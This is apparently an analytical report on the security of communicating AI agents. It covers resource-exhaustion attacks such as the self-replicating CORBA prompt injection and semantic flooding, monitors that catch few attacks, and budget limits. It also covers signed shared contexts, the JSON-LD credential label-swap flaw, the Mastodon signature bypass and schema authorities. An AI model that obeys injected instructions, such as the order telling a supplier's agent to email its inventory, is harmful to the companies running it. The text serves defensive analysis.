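In groups of ten, the attack blocked 30 to 92 per cent of the agents, depending on the model and framework. It peaked within about two rounds when all the agents shared one conversation, and about four to eight when they could talk only to certain neighbours. A language model that monitored the messages for danger intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks.

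CORBA usually did better than an older, cruder attack. The main exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo when all the agents shared one conversation. In groups of five such agents built with AutoGen, CORBA blocked 22 per cent of the agents, while the older attack blocked 74 per cent. All the commercial models tested are now obsolete, and the researchers give no figures for tokens or money. CORBA is a prompt injection that copies itself, so a model can defeat it by refusing to obey, whereas semantic flooding uses clarification requests that are part of the model's normal job.

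A loop between agents can cost money very slowly. In an experiment with live agents, described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than the owner asked two agents to keep replying to each other, each time with a thought and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 18 cents at 3 dollars per million. Two earlier attempts to start a loop had ended by themselves within minutes, though another left two background programs running with no end point.

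The same researchers disabled an agent's email server with about ten messages, each carrying an attachment of roughly 10 megabytes. This old-fashioned attack on storage worked long before any model budget ran out. A company that monitors only token use could overlook easier ways to take its agents offline.

A loop can also do damage by reaching a limit that the developer set for safety. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), two hostile websites manipulated a shopping agent and a research agent into handing the same task back and forth until they used up their allowed steps. The limit kept the cost down, but the run ended with an error and the user got no result.

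*From Thinker to Society* (2026) argues that exhausting one agent that hands out tasks can stall every agent that depends on it. The claim is plausible but not based on measurement. If it is correct, a coordinating agent would be a better target than many ordinary ones.

### What the defences cost honest users

The limit of ten queries a minute would also affect honest businesses. In the flight data that the Cisco group later used, about 17 per cent of requests were ambiguous. If a travel agency's agent received the same share of ambiguous requests, it would reach the limit at 58 customer requests a minute. A small agency would stay under the limit, but a large one would need an exemption, and attackers would then want to take over the exempt agent.

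Budgets limit tokens, money or steps instead of messages. This bounds the damage but does not necessarily stop the attack. When Zhou and colleagues capped the tokens and tool calls in their simulator, most of the attacks still succeeded and used as much of the allowance as they could.

Zhang and colleagues got better results with a more careful set of limits. Before each model call, they checked the size of the input, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the total cost. These checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay and 23 of 25 live attacks. The provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

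The researchers then built seven attacks that stayed below particular thresholds. None cost more than 10.5 cents before a check stopped it. That is a good result for one session, but an attacker who can open 10,000 sessions could still cost the victim about $1,000. A budget for each session has the same weakness as a limit for each identity.

These limits also interrupted honest users' work. In one test, the standard limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 long workflows, each of which needed eight to twelve steps. Applying that limit only when the input was growing suspiciously fixed this, but the 10-cent spending cap still stopped seven workflows. In another test, a fixed 10-cent cap let 13 of 24 tasks finish. It interrupted nine of the others after nine of their ten steps, wasting nearly all the money spent on them. A rule that released up to 16 cents as the work progressed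 let 22 finish, but it also allowed more spending, so the test can't show whether checking progress helped.

Shortening the record of a session is less disruptive. On tasks that depended on earlier tool results, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases with each of two providers when the software deleted those results, but in 10 and 11 of 12 when it replaced them with short summaries of the facts. In separate tasks, keeping the full results cost 21 to 36 per cent more than deleting or summarising them. Summaries therefore seem worth using even when there is no attack, and ordinary code can produce them without another model call.

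In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) designed a token budget that an agent can't renew by failing. A trusted program divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each a single allowance of tokens, based on what honest runs needed. Before every model call, the program sets aside the most tokens the call could use, so the total can't exceed the task's cap. Retrying, restarting or renaming the agent brings no new allowance. An interrupted subtask can draw on a small reserve, but all the subtasks share that reserve and it is never refilled.

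This prevents an attacker from causing errors to obtain fresh budgets. But the operator has to know the subtasks in advance and confirm their completion in its own records, for instance by checking that an order exists. That suits a company's internal workflow better than an open conversation with a stranger's agent. The design also doesn't limit how many tasks strangers can start, only the budget for each task.

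Attackers can use extra identities or sessions to get around every limit except a cap on the company's total spending. Once a flood of requests reaches that cap, the agent stops answering everyone. The company needs the cap to avoid a bill it can't pay, but it also needs a way to decide whose requests to answer while money remains.

Cheap checks that run before the model can make the budget last longer. Code can answer a query from the schema, reuse an earlier answer or reject an exact repeat. A more complete schema lets fewer questions reach the model, but an attacker will ask about whatever it leaves out, and a company that refuses all such questions will also turn away customers with unusual needs. The checks have to stay simple, because a filter that runs its own language model gives the attacker another model to exhaust, with token use up to 115.8 times normal in *From Shield to Target*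 (2026).

A fee paid by the sender would address amplification directly. If every query carried a fee of 0.6 cents, the attacker in the example would pay as much as the victim and would gain nothing by using a thousand identities instead of one. But a travel agency that handles 100 requests a minute, 17 per cent of them ambiguous, would pay about 150 dollars a day. Refunding the fee after a purchase would help agencies that buy, but not those that compare several sellers. Fees could also tempt sellers to publish vague definitions and earn money from the resulting questions. The agents would also need a payment system, and attackers could target its payment context.

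Giving priority to known partners may be the most practical choice for a company with regular customers. With a daily budget of 1,000 dollars, it could reserve 800 for partners with a history of completed orders and leave 200 for everyone else. The flood in the example would use up the 200 in less than four minutes, and the partners would not notice. New customers would get no service until the next day, and an attacker who took over a partner's agent could still use the reserved money. This approach also gives up part of the purpose of shared contexts, which is to let agents do business with companies they have never dealt with.

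Few developers have adopted even the simpler limits. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 public MCP projects and found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. When they reported the risk to the maintainers of MCP's Python development kit, the maintainers replied that the application running the agent is responsible for controlling what goes back into the model's input. The application can do this because it has access to both the budget and the task, but its developer has to write the limits.

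## What does a signature on a context prove?

In version 3 of the Cisco paper, the main defence against false definitions is a schema authority's signature on the context. Fleming and colleagues would make the check part of the semantic handshake:

1. A schema authority signs the context file, including its version number, with a secret key.
2. The agents exchange the signed file during the handshake.
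3. The receiving agent checks the signature with the authority's public key, which came with the agent's software.
4. It compares the version with the oldest one it accepts. An agent that requires version 2.0 of the payment context rejects every 1.x version.
5. If both checks succeed, the agents lock the context.

A valid signature shows that someone with the authority's key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, so the agent need not trust whoever delivered it. Without an authority's key, an attacker who takes over a registry can't swap the payment fields unnoticed, and a customer can't slip a supplier an altered copy during the handshake.

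The signature gives less protection against a context with a similar name. If an attacker publishes `urn:contexts:payments:v1.1` and persuades any accepted authority to sign it, the check will succeed because the file is what that authority signed. To detect the substitution, the agent also has to notice the extra "s" in the name.

The version check matters because old signatures stay valid. Fleming and colleagues imagine that version 1.0 of the payment context had an ambiguity that let someone spend the same money twice, and that version 2.0 fixed it. The authority signed version 1.0, so an agent that checked only the signature would still accept it.

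### What the check leaves open

A signature does not guarantee that a definition is sound. If an authority forgets to state whether `amount` includes tax and then signs the file, every agent will still verify it successfully.

Two agents can also verify the same file and then apply it differently. In Wu and Xiao's test of redefined words, GPT-6 Astra nearly always used the new meaning, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often did not. Version 3 would add another source of disagreement by letting a context describe vague ideas, such as "a stylish hotel", with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent meaning. Embeddings from different models are not comparable. Fleming and colleagues call this an open research problem and suggest that agents agree on one embedding model during the handshake.

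The signed file may not contain all the definitions in use, because two agents can add new ones during a conversation, and no authority has signed those.

A signed context does not make a message harmless either. The beer order with an instruction to email the inventory list would fit a correctly signed supply-chain context. A signature on the message would identify the sender, which would help an investigator, but the instruction would still reach the supplier's model. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) makes a similar distinction about its protocol for shared records, which proves who wrote an entry and who had permission to write it, but leaves the entry's meaning to a separate layer.

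The data a program uses can also differ from the data someone signed. This mismatch has already caused security flaws in software that uses a format closely resembling a shared context.

### A credential with swapped labels

JSON-LD is a form of JSON in which a linked file, called a context, gives each field name its meaning. The context maps a short name such as `firstName` to a full web address that stands for the same concept everywhere. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, uses JSON-LD for verifiable credentials, which are digital versions of documents such as driving licences and degrees. An issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it.

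Data Integrity, one of W3C's signing schemes, can transform a credential before signing it. In *Verifiable Credential Data Integrity 1.0*, Longley and Sporny (2024) describe how software transforms the data, hashes the result and signs the hash. For JSON-LD, the transformation can replace every short name with its full address and turn the credential into a list of separate statements in a fixed order. The same signature then stays valid when someone rewrites the credential in another format, and related methods let the holder reveal only part of it.

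The list contains no short names, so the signature does not cover them. It does not cover the context file either. Suppose a 17-year-old with a job holds a credential that records both facts, and presents it with an altered context:

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of `employed` in the context | Has a job | Is an adult |
| Meaning of `over18` in the context | Is an adult | Has a job |
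| Value of `employed` | Yes | No |
| Value of `over18` | No | Yes |
| Signed statements | Has a job: yes. Is an adult: no | Has a job: yes. Is an adult: no |

The signed statements are identical, so the signature is valid in both cases. A bar whose software checks the signature and then looks for a field called `over18` will serve the teenager. This is much the same attack as the swapped payment fields, except that an honest issuer has signed the data.

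MATTR, a credential technology company, reported the problem privately to the specification's editors on 8 May 2024. tplooker (2024) published it on 21 June as an issue titled *Multiple significant security vulnerabilities in the design of data integrity* in W3C's public discussion of the specification. The report described two ways to change the meaning of signed terms. The first is to redefine terms that get their meaning from a default vocabulary. JSON-LD lets an author mark a term as protected so that a later context can't redefine it, but that protection doesn't extend to these terms. The second is to replace the whole context file, which a holder can do because the signature doesn't cover it.

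### Was it a flaw in the standard or in the software?

The editors replied that both routes were the same attack and that it worked only against careless verifiers. They argued that two documents with different contexts are different documents, and that no program should assume it knows what `over18` means in a context it has never seen. They compared the attack to having two schemas for a `firstName` field, one defining it as a person's given name and the other as the name spoken first in Japan, which is typically a surname. A program that ignored the schema would get some names wrong even if every signature were valid.

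The editors also examined MATTR's demonstration, which had added the malicious context to the list of files that the software trusted. When they removed it from the list, verification failed. According to the editors, a careful verifier can either reject any context it does not recognise or convert the document to a context it knows before reading any field. In the example, conversion would turn the teenager's `over18` back into "no".

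The critics accepted that verifiers must understand the context but objected to requiring this before the signature is checked. According to tplooker, a signature should reduce what a verifier has to trust in advance. With most signature formats, the verifier needs only the issuer's public key and can discard a message that fails the check without interpreting it. Data Integrity also requires a trustworthy copy of every context the issuer might use, because the software needs those files to check the signature. Another participant added that any processing before the signature check gives an attacker more code to attack.

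One supporter of the design answered that the necessary safeguard was a few lines of code that compare the document's contexts with an accepted list. tplooker raised three objections. The list holds addresses, but verification uses the files at those addresses. A document can include definitions directly instead of linking to them. Two contexts that are each acceptable may define the same term differently, so an attacker could combine them to give the term a false meaning.

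That last objection has some basis in how the format works. MATTR's *Tamper proofing*, a guide to the company's own credential platform, explains that when two contexts define the same term, the definition in the one lower in the list applies. A verifier that approves each context separately without checking their order may therefore approve a combination nobody intended.

Accepted lists are also awkward when many organisations add their own terms. One critic gave the example of two regional licensing departments, Foo and Bar, which share a basic vocabulary for driving licences and each add a few local fields. A verifier in Foo that only wants to know whether someone can drive would still have to list the contexts of Bar and every other department, and keep them up to date. Conversion, the editors' alternative, handles this better because it gives the shared fields their familiar names and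 the local ones full web addresses, which the verifier can ignore.

The editors were right about what a verifier should do, but they weakened their case slightly by remarking that it was concerning for a company with MATTR's knowledge to build software that failed in this way. If specialists can overlook the context check, ordinary developers will too, and "the signature is valid" is easy to misread. The editors drew a similar conclusion and proposed clearer requirements and tests with malicious contexts.

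### What W3C requires now

Sporny (2025), one of the editors, listed Data Integrity among the specifications ready for publication that April, and van der Hiel (2025) announced the Verifiable Credentials 2.0 family as a W3C standard on 15 May. The editors kept the design and made the context check compulsory. According to W3C's *vc data integrity*, the editors' maintained text of the standard, an application must validate the contexts after it has verified the signature, using the method in the standard or one that protects equally well. The standard method has four parts:

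- The document's list of contexts must match the application's own list exactly, including the order.
- No part of the document may contain further definitions of its own.
- Each context file must match a known good copy or hash.
- If any of these checks fails, the application must reject the document or convert it to its own context.

This answers all three of tplooker's objections to a simple list of addresses. By default, JSON-LD software silently drops any field that the context does not define, so W3C also requires an error when the transformation drops a field. Without that rule, an issuer could believe it had signed a field that the signature did not cover.

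The complaint about timing is only partly resolved, because the signature check may still use a context that the application has not yet approved. Applications can avoid this by loading only local copies of contexts, and the standard recommends permanent copies for software in daily use. It makes an exception for digital wallets that accept credentials from any issuer, because they may have to fetch contexts from the network.

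W3C also published a standard based on the critics' preferred approach. Michael Jones, one of its editors, describes it on his blog, self issued, as a simple way to sign credentials with widely used signature formats. He sided with the critics in 2024 and says he is "not a fan of JSON-LD". Developers can now choose either approach for the same kind of credential, which suggests that W3C left the argument unresolved.

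### How a withdrawn repost became a repost

In two flaws disclosed in June 2026, the processed data again differed from the signed data, but without any change to the definitions. Mastodon is free software for running social network servers, which exchange JSON-LD messages describing users' actions. When a user withdraws a repost, the user's server sends a signed withdrawal message with the original repost nested inside it.

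Anthropic's *LD-Signature bypass via JSON-LD named-graph restructuring* explains that Mastodon checked the signature against a list of statements but decided what to do by looking at the outermost part of the JSON. In a signed withdrawal of a repost, the list contained one statement about the repost and another about its withdrawal. Only the nesting showed whether the message made the repost or withdrew it, and the list did not preserve the nesting. Someone could therefore rearrange a signed withdrawal so that the receiving server treated it as a new repost by the same user. The signature remained valid because it did not cover the nesting.

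An attacker could only bring back reposts that the user had withdrawn, and could not attribute other content to the user. The flaw scored 5.3 out of 10, or medium, on the usual scale for rating software flaws. But Doyensec, the security firm that reported it to Mastodon, rated its severity as high because it bypassed the signature completely and needed no stolen key. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw by reading the code.

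Mastodon had already strengthened this check after an earlier flaw in 2022, by converting signed messages to its own trusted context before acting on them. The W3C editors later recommended this as one of several remedies. Conversion restores the right name for each value, so it protects against swapped labels. It could not restore the nesting, because the JSON-LD feature that allowed the rearrangement works the same way under every context.

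Fedify, a library for building servers that can exchange messages with Mastodon, had the same weakness. Its developers now convert each signed message to a local context and reject the constructs that allow rearrangement. NVD's *CVE-2026-42462 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes the Fedify flaw as an "interpretation conflict", among other categories. OSV's *Mastodon* (2026) lists fixes for three release lines of Mastodon.

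Mastodon and Fedify used a signature format older than W3C's standard, and Mastodon's code discarded the labels separating one group of statements from another when it stored them, so these flaws are not direct evidence against the standard. Keeping those labels would have been the more correct repair, but Doyensec advised against it because it would have changed the hash of every signed message, and servers would have rejected one another's signatures until all of them had upgraded. Doyensec instead recommended refusing messages that contain the risky constructs, which Mastodon itself never produces. A transformation is hard to correct once many independent servers depend on it, and the same would be true of one chosen for agents.

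An agent could have the same problem if its semantic layer verified a list of statements and then passed the original JSON to the model. A cancellation often contains the order it cancels, so the model might act on the order even though the partner had signed a cancellation. Nobody has demonstrated this against a semantic layer. But version 3 would allow contexts written in RDF, the family of formats that includes JSON-LD, and its security section does not specify which form of a context or message anyone would sign.

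### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the exact bytes | Any change to names, order or nesting | Someone changes a file that the message only links to | A reformatted message needs a new signature |
| Name the context by its hash | A different file under the same name | Both sides accept a bad definition | Every correction creates a new name |
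| Keep trusted local copies | Changes at the registry or in transit | A program ignores the context altogether | Someone must install and update each copy |
| Convert to a known context | Swapped field names | Someone rearranges the nesting | Software must process hostile data first |

Signing the exact bytes would have stopped both the swapped labels and the false repost. It also lets software check the signature before interpreting anything. But if a message links to its context, the signature covers the link and not the file behind it. The sender can protect the file too by putting its hash in the signed message. W3C allows issuers to include such hashes for linked files but does not require them. One participant in the 2024 discussion wanted hashes to be mandatory for contexts and checked as part of verifying the signature.

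Agora already names its protocol documents by hash. CoordX, described in a November 2026 white paper by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, does the same with a "type", a short document that sets out how to read part of a shared record. Each record refers to its type by hash, and a readable name such as `tracker/1` is only for display. CoordX also restricts the language for writing a type's rules, so that every evaluation ends and gives the same result to everyone who holds the same entries. The parties still have to choose a type whose rules they accept and the software that will apply them.

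CoordX goes further than a signed context by also fixing how programs apply the definitions, but it does not fix how a language model reads free text. In one of the paper's examples, a document needs approval from several people in turn, and each decision can include a note. The rules can reject a decision made out of turn, but if an agent's model reads the note, an instruction inside it is as dangerous as the one in the beer order. The white paper does not measure speed under load.

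Hashes also complicate updates. They have no order, so an agent can't tell from their hashes which of two contexts is newer, and it can't apply a minimum version. Somebody has to publish a statement that version 2.0 of the payment context is the file with a particular hash, and the natural way to let agents verify that statement is to sign it. Hashes and signatures therefore work best together, with the hash identifying the file and the signature identifying who vouches for it.

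Local copies are the safest choice for a company with a few regular partners, but they make it hard to deal with a stranger whose context nobody has installed. A list of approved hashes is a little more flexible, since the agent can fetch the file from anywhere and check its hash against the list. Conversion is the most open of the four remedies and the only one that has failed in practice. It seems worth using only on messages whose nesting the signature already covers.

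For agents that have locked a single context, the simplest approach is probably to sign the exact bytes of each message and include the context's hash. W3C accepted the risks of transforming data because credential holders want to reformat their credentials and reveal parts of them. Two agents that have just agreed on a format have much less need to do either.

### What A2A and MCP sign

A2A has let publishers sign their agent cards since version 0.3, released in 2025, but does not require it. Before signing, the publisher puts the JSON into a standard form that fixes the order of the fields and the spacing. This step does not replace labels with meanings from another file, so the labels stay in the signed data and the `over18` trick would break the signature.

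A signed card lets other agents confirm who published it, but the signature does not cover what the card's agent later sends. If the card names an extension, the signature covers the address that identifies the extension but not the definitions stored there, so an agent that fetches them has to verify them separately.

MCP gives the receiver less to check. In a table comparing agent protocols, Hyland-Wood and colleagues indicate that the receiver cannot check meanings in MCP and must trust the server. They copied the MCP row from an earlier paper, but it is consistent with the finding by Anbiaee and colleagues that MCP clients recognise a server without cryptographic proof of who runs it.

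*InterSAGE* (August 2026) proposes adding such proof around both protocols. A tool's provider would issue a signed credential for the tool, tied to the identity of the agent that offers it, and a global registry would sign a credential for the agent. In the experiment with two payment tools of the same name, a client that demanded the approved company's credential could have told them apart. The credential would still not show that the calling model uses "receiver" in the sense the tool's author intended.

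### Signed prompts and signed histories

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies signatures to what agents do with their instructions. In the paper, "context" means an agent's history and working state, such as earlier messages and tool results, not a set of shared definitions.

In their system, an agent signs every prompt, including those it writes for itself while working on a task. Each new prompt carries the text and signature of its parent and of the user's original request, along with a policy listing what the agent may and may not use. The new policy permits only what the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation all permit, and it forbids whatever any of them forbids. A prompt can therefore never have more permissions than its parent. If the user's request rules out reading passwords, no later prompt in the chain can allow it, whatever justification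 the model generates. A separate program checks the signature and the policy before any tool runs.

The system also protects the history by computing a new hash after each step from the previous hash, the signature on the request, and the result. Inserting, deleting or editing an earlier step changes every hash that follows, so tampering is easy to detect. Each request includes a counter, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old request.

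These guarantees hold whatever the model does, so they are stronger than any filter's success rate. Even a hostile agent with its own signing key can't enlarge its permissions or write to another agent's history. But Rajagopalan and Rao state that the system does not verify intent or prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. They also name policy writing as the biggest limitation, because the system enforces whatever policy it is given, even an incomplete one.

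In the beer example, the system would block the email to an outside address if the supplier's policy forbade such emails. But if the supplier's agent may write to trading partners, and the attacker is one, the email would pass every signature and permission check.

Similarly, the hash chain shows that a result came from an authorised request and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the result was true. When an agent reads a forged correction from a document store, as in Wang and Mannby's experiment, the forgery enters the history through a legitimate request and gets a valid hash. A false definition fetched from a registry would also get a valid hash.

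Rajagopalan and Rao report that they detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8 per cent overhead. They describe the categories as exhaustive, but this seems doubtful because a falsehood that looks true does not fit comfortably into any of them. They illustrate each category with one attack but do not say how many attacks they ran, and they leave the full evaluation to later appendices. They also add an optional score for how far a prompt has drifted from the user's original request, to catch harmful requests in innocent wording. A language model may compute that score, so it is less certain than a signature check.

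The guarantees assume that nobody can break the cryptography, that model providers deliver their models' outputs unmodified, and that nobody compromises the global agent registry. The checking program looks up each agent's public key in that registry. Anyone who could replace an agent's key there could sign requests in that agent's name, and the program would accept them.

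## Who would run the schema authorities?

Version 3 of the Cisco paper splits the job between industry bodies and individual companies. Fleming and colleagues want industry consortiums or standards bodies to run the authorities for public contexts such as travel and healthcare. Their invented example is a "Travel Industry Agent Protocol Alliance". Each authority would keep a revocation list of contexts that agents should no longer accept. Agents would ship with root certificates containing the authorities' public keys.

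A company could sign its own private contexts, which only agents inside the company would accept. When a bank's agent communicated with a hospital's agent, their authorities could recognise each other's signatures or rely on an intermediary.

### One context from publication to withdrawal

Suppose a payments authority publishes a context that also covers gift vouchers:

1. In January, the authority signs version 1.0, and thousands of agents fetch it.
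2. In June, a researcher notices that the context doesn't define when a voucher stops being valid. Some agents cancel it when a shop accepts it, others when the shop reports the sale. In between, a customer can spend the same 100-dollar voucher at another shop.
3. On a Monday, the authority signs version 2.0, which settles the question, and adds 1.0 to its revocation list. The new number is 2.0 and not 1.1 because the change breaks compatibility.
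4. An agent that downloads the list that evening refuses 1.0 from then on.
5. An agent that downloads the list every Sunday still has the previous day's copy. It accepts 1.0 for six more days, because the old signature is still valid, unless its owner has raised its minimum version.

The delay could be longer if agents check the list only during the handshake, since they can store an agreed context and skip the handshake next time. Fleming and colleagues require agents to check "periodically" but don't give an interval or say whether a withdrawal ends stored sessions.

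Withdrawing a context is also more disruptive than withdrawing a web certificate. A website with a new certificate looks the same to its visitors, but a new version of a context changes what messages mean, so every company using it has to adapt its software. The authority can either cut off companies that haven't adapted or leave the flaw open until they do. Large certificate authorities present a similar dilemma, which *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) calls the "too-big-to-be-revoked" problem.

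### When an attacker controls the authority

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers worldwide accepted. According to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the official investigation, an intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which someone used for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. The certificate came to light on 28 August, when its contents appeared online.

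Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates and the logs were on the same servers. Since nobody could list every certificate that needed revoking, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and the company went bankrupt. The change reached users through software updates from Mozilla, Microsoft, Google and Apple (CISA, *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate*, 2011).

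A thief with a payments authority's key could likewise sign a context with the sender and receiver swapped, and every agent that trusted the authority would accept it. Another authority's key might also work, since Version 3 has no rule to stop a travel authority from signing a payment context. On the web, any authority can issue a certificate for any site, and a 2015 study by Liu and colleagues counted 222 root certificates on Apple's desktop system. Agents could fairly easily enforce a rule limiting each authority to its own subject, because a context's name includes its subject.

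DigiNotar's removal also exposed a risk in mutual recognition. Mozilla (2011) found that deleting DigiNotar's root certificate was not enough, because its certificates could still pass if another authority had cross-signed them, vouching for DigiNotar with its own signature. Mozilla therefore had to mark DigiNotar as explicitly distrusted. If the payments and healthcare authorities recognised each other this way, agents that dropped the payments authority might still accept its contexts through the healthcare authority.

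### Public logs

Public logs make false certificates easier to find. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a log that accepts new certificates but never deletes old ones. The log hashes each certificate, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash represents the whole log. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies the few hashes needed to recompute that final one, about 20 for a log of a million certificates. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

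Logging doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but a website's owner can watch the log for certificates it never ordered. Laurie and colleagues note that the method would work for any kind of data, so authorities could log contexts too. A program could then quickly detect that an authority had signed two different files as payment 1.1.

A harmful change in a new schema version would be harder to spot than a wrongly issued certificate. Google knows which certificates it has ordered, but nobody owns the definition of `amount` in the same way, so someone has to read version 1.2 and notice that the amount now includes tax. A dishonest log could also show different contents to different users, which is why Laurie and colleagues say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

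### Revocation and expiry

The revocation of web certificates worked poorly for years. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, examined about five million certificates and found that authorities had revoked more than 8 per cent of them. They then tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that no mobile browser checked for revocation. On desktops, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when it could not find out whether the authority had revoked it.

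Engineers call this behaviour soft-fail. It keeps websites available when an authority's server is down, but an attacker can turn off the check by blocking the connection to that server. *F-PKI* (2021) quotes the security engineer Adam Langley, who compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The alternative, hard-fail, refuses any certificate of unknown status. If agents treated contexts the same way, an outage at the payments authority could halt all payments between them.

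Online queries also reduce privacy. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, shut down its query service in August 2025, mainly because it could learn from each query which website someone was visiting (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). A schema authority would similarly learn from a query about a context what kind of business a company was doing.

Firefox now avoids these problems by downloading the whole list. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a compressed record of about four million revocations, which desktop versions of the browser update every 12 hours, downloading an average of 300 kilobytes a day. The same approach should be easier for contexts, because there would be far fewer of them. Even uncompressed, a list of 32-byte hashes for 10,000 withdrawn contexts would take up only 320 kilobytes.

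The web is also moving to certificates that expire sooner. In April 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). The ballot's supporters argue that revocation depends on several parties acting in time, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last 160 hours, but it has no plan to make them the default because not every website has automated its renewals (McPherrin, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, 2026).

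Version 3 relies on revocation lists, but a schema authority could use expiry too. Every week it would sign a short statement that the file with a certain hash is still current, without changing the file itself. Once the authority stopped renewing payment 1.0, even an agent that never downloaded a list would reject it within a week. Agents could show each other the latest statement during the handshake, so they would not have to contact the authority themselves. But if the authority went offline for more than a week, its users could not trade.

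### Checking a name and judging a meaning

Schema authorities would differ from web certificate authorities in how they decide what to sign. To get an ordinary web certificate, the applicant typically has to place data chosen by the authority at an address on the website. A program fetches the data and checks that it matches the original. If it does, the applicant controls the site, and the authority doesn't have to judge whether the site is any good.

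No such test can show that a payment context defines `amount` well. A program can check that the file has the right format, that the stated publisher signed it, and that version 1.2 keeps all the fields of version 1.1. It can't predict that companies in two countries will interpret `amount` differently. Predicting that takes people who know the trade, and they may disagree. Roy Chua, an analyst at AvidThink, said of Cisco's later plans that there is "plenty of work" between a shared message schema and a shared meaning (Fierce Network, *Cisco is building an "Internet of Cognition"*).

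An authority could avoid this judgement by certifying only that a named consortium published the file. Much of that work could be automated, and it would stop impostors. The consortium would be responsible for the quality of the definitions. Fleming and colleagues don't separate certifying the publisher from judging the definitions. Their authorities would also withdraw contexts with security flaws, so they would need staff who can recognise a bad definition and fix it quickly.

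### Who decides what "payment" means?

An authority that can withdraw a definition can disrupt all the trade that depends on that definition. In March 2022, the certificate authority Thawte revoked certificates belonging to some Russian banks, and observers speculated that this was a form of sanction, according to APNIC's *What's going on with certificate revocation?* (2022). Browser makers have even more power, because they choose which authorities to accept. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla were the only browser makers that voted on the 2025 ballot.

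Users debated this power when Firefox dropped DigiNotar. In the comments on Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Ken Dawber objected that Mozilla had acted as "judge, jury and executioner" and had harmed DigiNotar's innocent customers. He wanted another competent authority to take temporary control instead. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that a new operator could not recall the false certificates already in use, and that leaving DigiNotar in place would put far more people at risk. He added that DigiNotar had no right to be included in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

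Veditz's reply is convincing on DigiNotar, but its last part would be weaker if applied to contexts. A company that switched to different agent software would still need to use the same vocabulary as its partners to do business with them. If large airlines dominated the travel authority, they might define a fare to suit themselves, and small agencies would have to accept it.

The CA/Browser Forum's voting rules suggest a partial remedy. A ballot needs two thirds of the votes from certificate authorities and a majority of those from browser makers, so neither group can impose a change on the other. A schema authority could likewise give a separate vote to the companies that use a context but did not write it.

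A new authority would also have trouble getting started. Developers have little reason to include the root certificate of an authority whose contexts nobody uses, and companies have little reason to adopt contexts that other agents reject. Fleming and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem. They hope for cross-industry agreement like the one that produced schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling web page content. That precedent is only mildly encouraging, because labelling errors on web pages rarely misdirect payments. More likely, a large retailer would start by signing a supply-chain context and requiring its suppliers to use it. An industry body could take over the context later, but companies would already be using the retailer's definitions.

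Rival authorities may define the same term differently. A hospital might treat a payment as complete when the insurer approves it, while a bank waits until the money arrives. If their authorities recognise each other, each agent will accept the other's signature, but the definitions will still conflict. The authorities can publish both definitions under separate names, and agents can choose one during the handshake for each conversation. This is better than forcing everyone to use one definition, but someone still has to write a translation between the hospital's records and the bank's.

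Version 3 doesn't address who would pay for the damage caused by a bad definition. If an ambiguous context cost 10,000 companies 500 dollars each, the total would be 5 million dollars, which could ruin a small consortium. An authority would therefore probably disclaim liability. Regular trading partners could name the context's hash in their contracts and agree who bears the loss if the definition proves ambiguous. Agents that have just met would have no such contract.

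### Doing without a central authority

CoordX, the system for shared records, has no schema authority. Anyone can publish a type, its equivalent of a context, and none has special standing. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that nobody can change the rules after a party has joined, because each record names its type by hash.

This prevents political withdrawals and stolen authority keys, but it also means nobody can withdraw a flawed type. A record keeps its old meaning until its users move to a new type. In the voucher example, the shops would have to hear about the problem some other way and agree on a replacement themselves. Three companies that share a contract could manage that, but it would be much harder for thousands of shops that have never met.

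*Beyond DNS* (2025), a proposal for a directory of agents, keeps the authorities but lets each client decide which ones to trust. Each of its "trust zones" could have its own rules for credentials and its own ways to revoke them. A client could accept only certain authorities, or require at least two independent audits. If agents required two independent signatures on every payment context, an attacker would have to compromise two authorities. This seems worth the extra work where money is involved, although two reviewers could still miss the same ambiguity.

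### What exists at the end of 2026

No schema authority appears to exist as of December 2026, not even as a pilot. In version 3, Fleming and colleagues suggested a pilot in a field such as travel or supply chains to show how an authority would sign, distribute and update contexts. The current version omits the suggestion.

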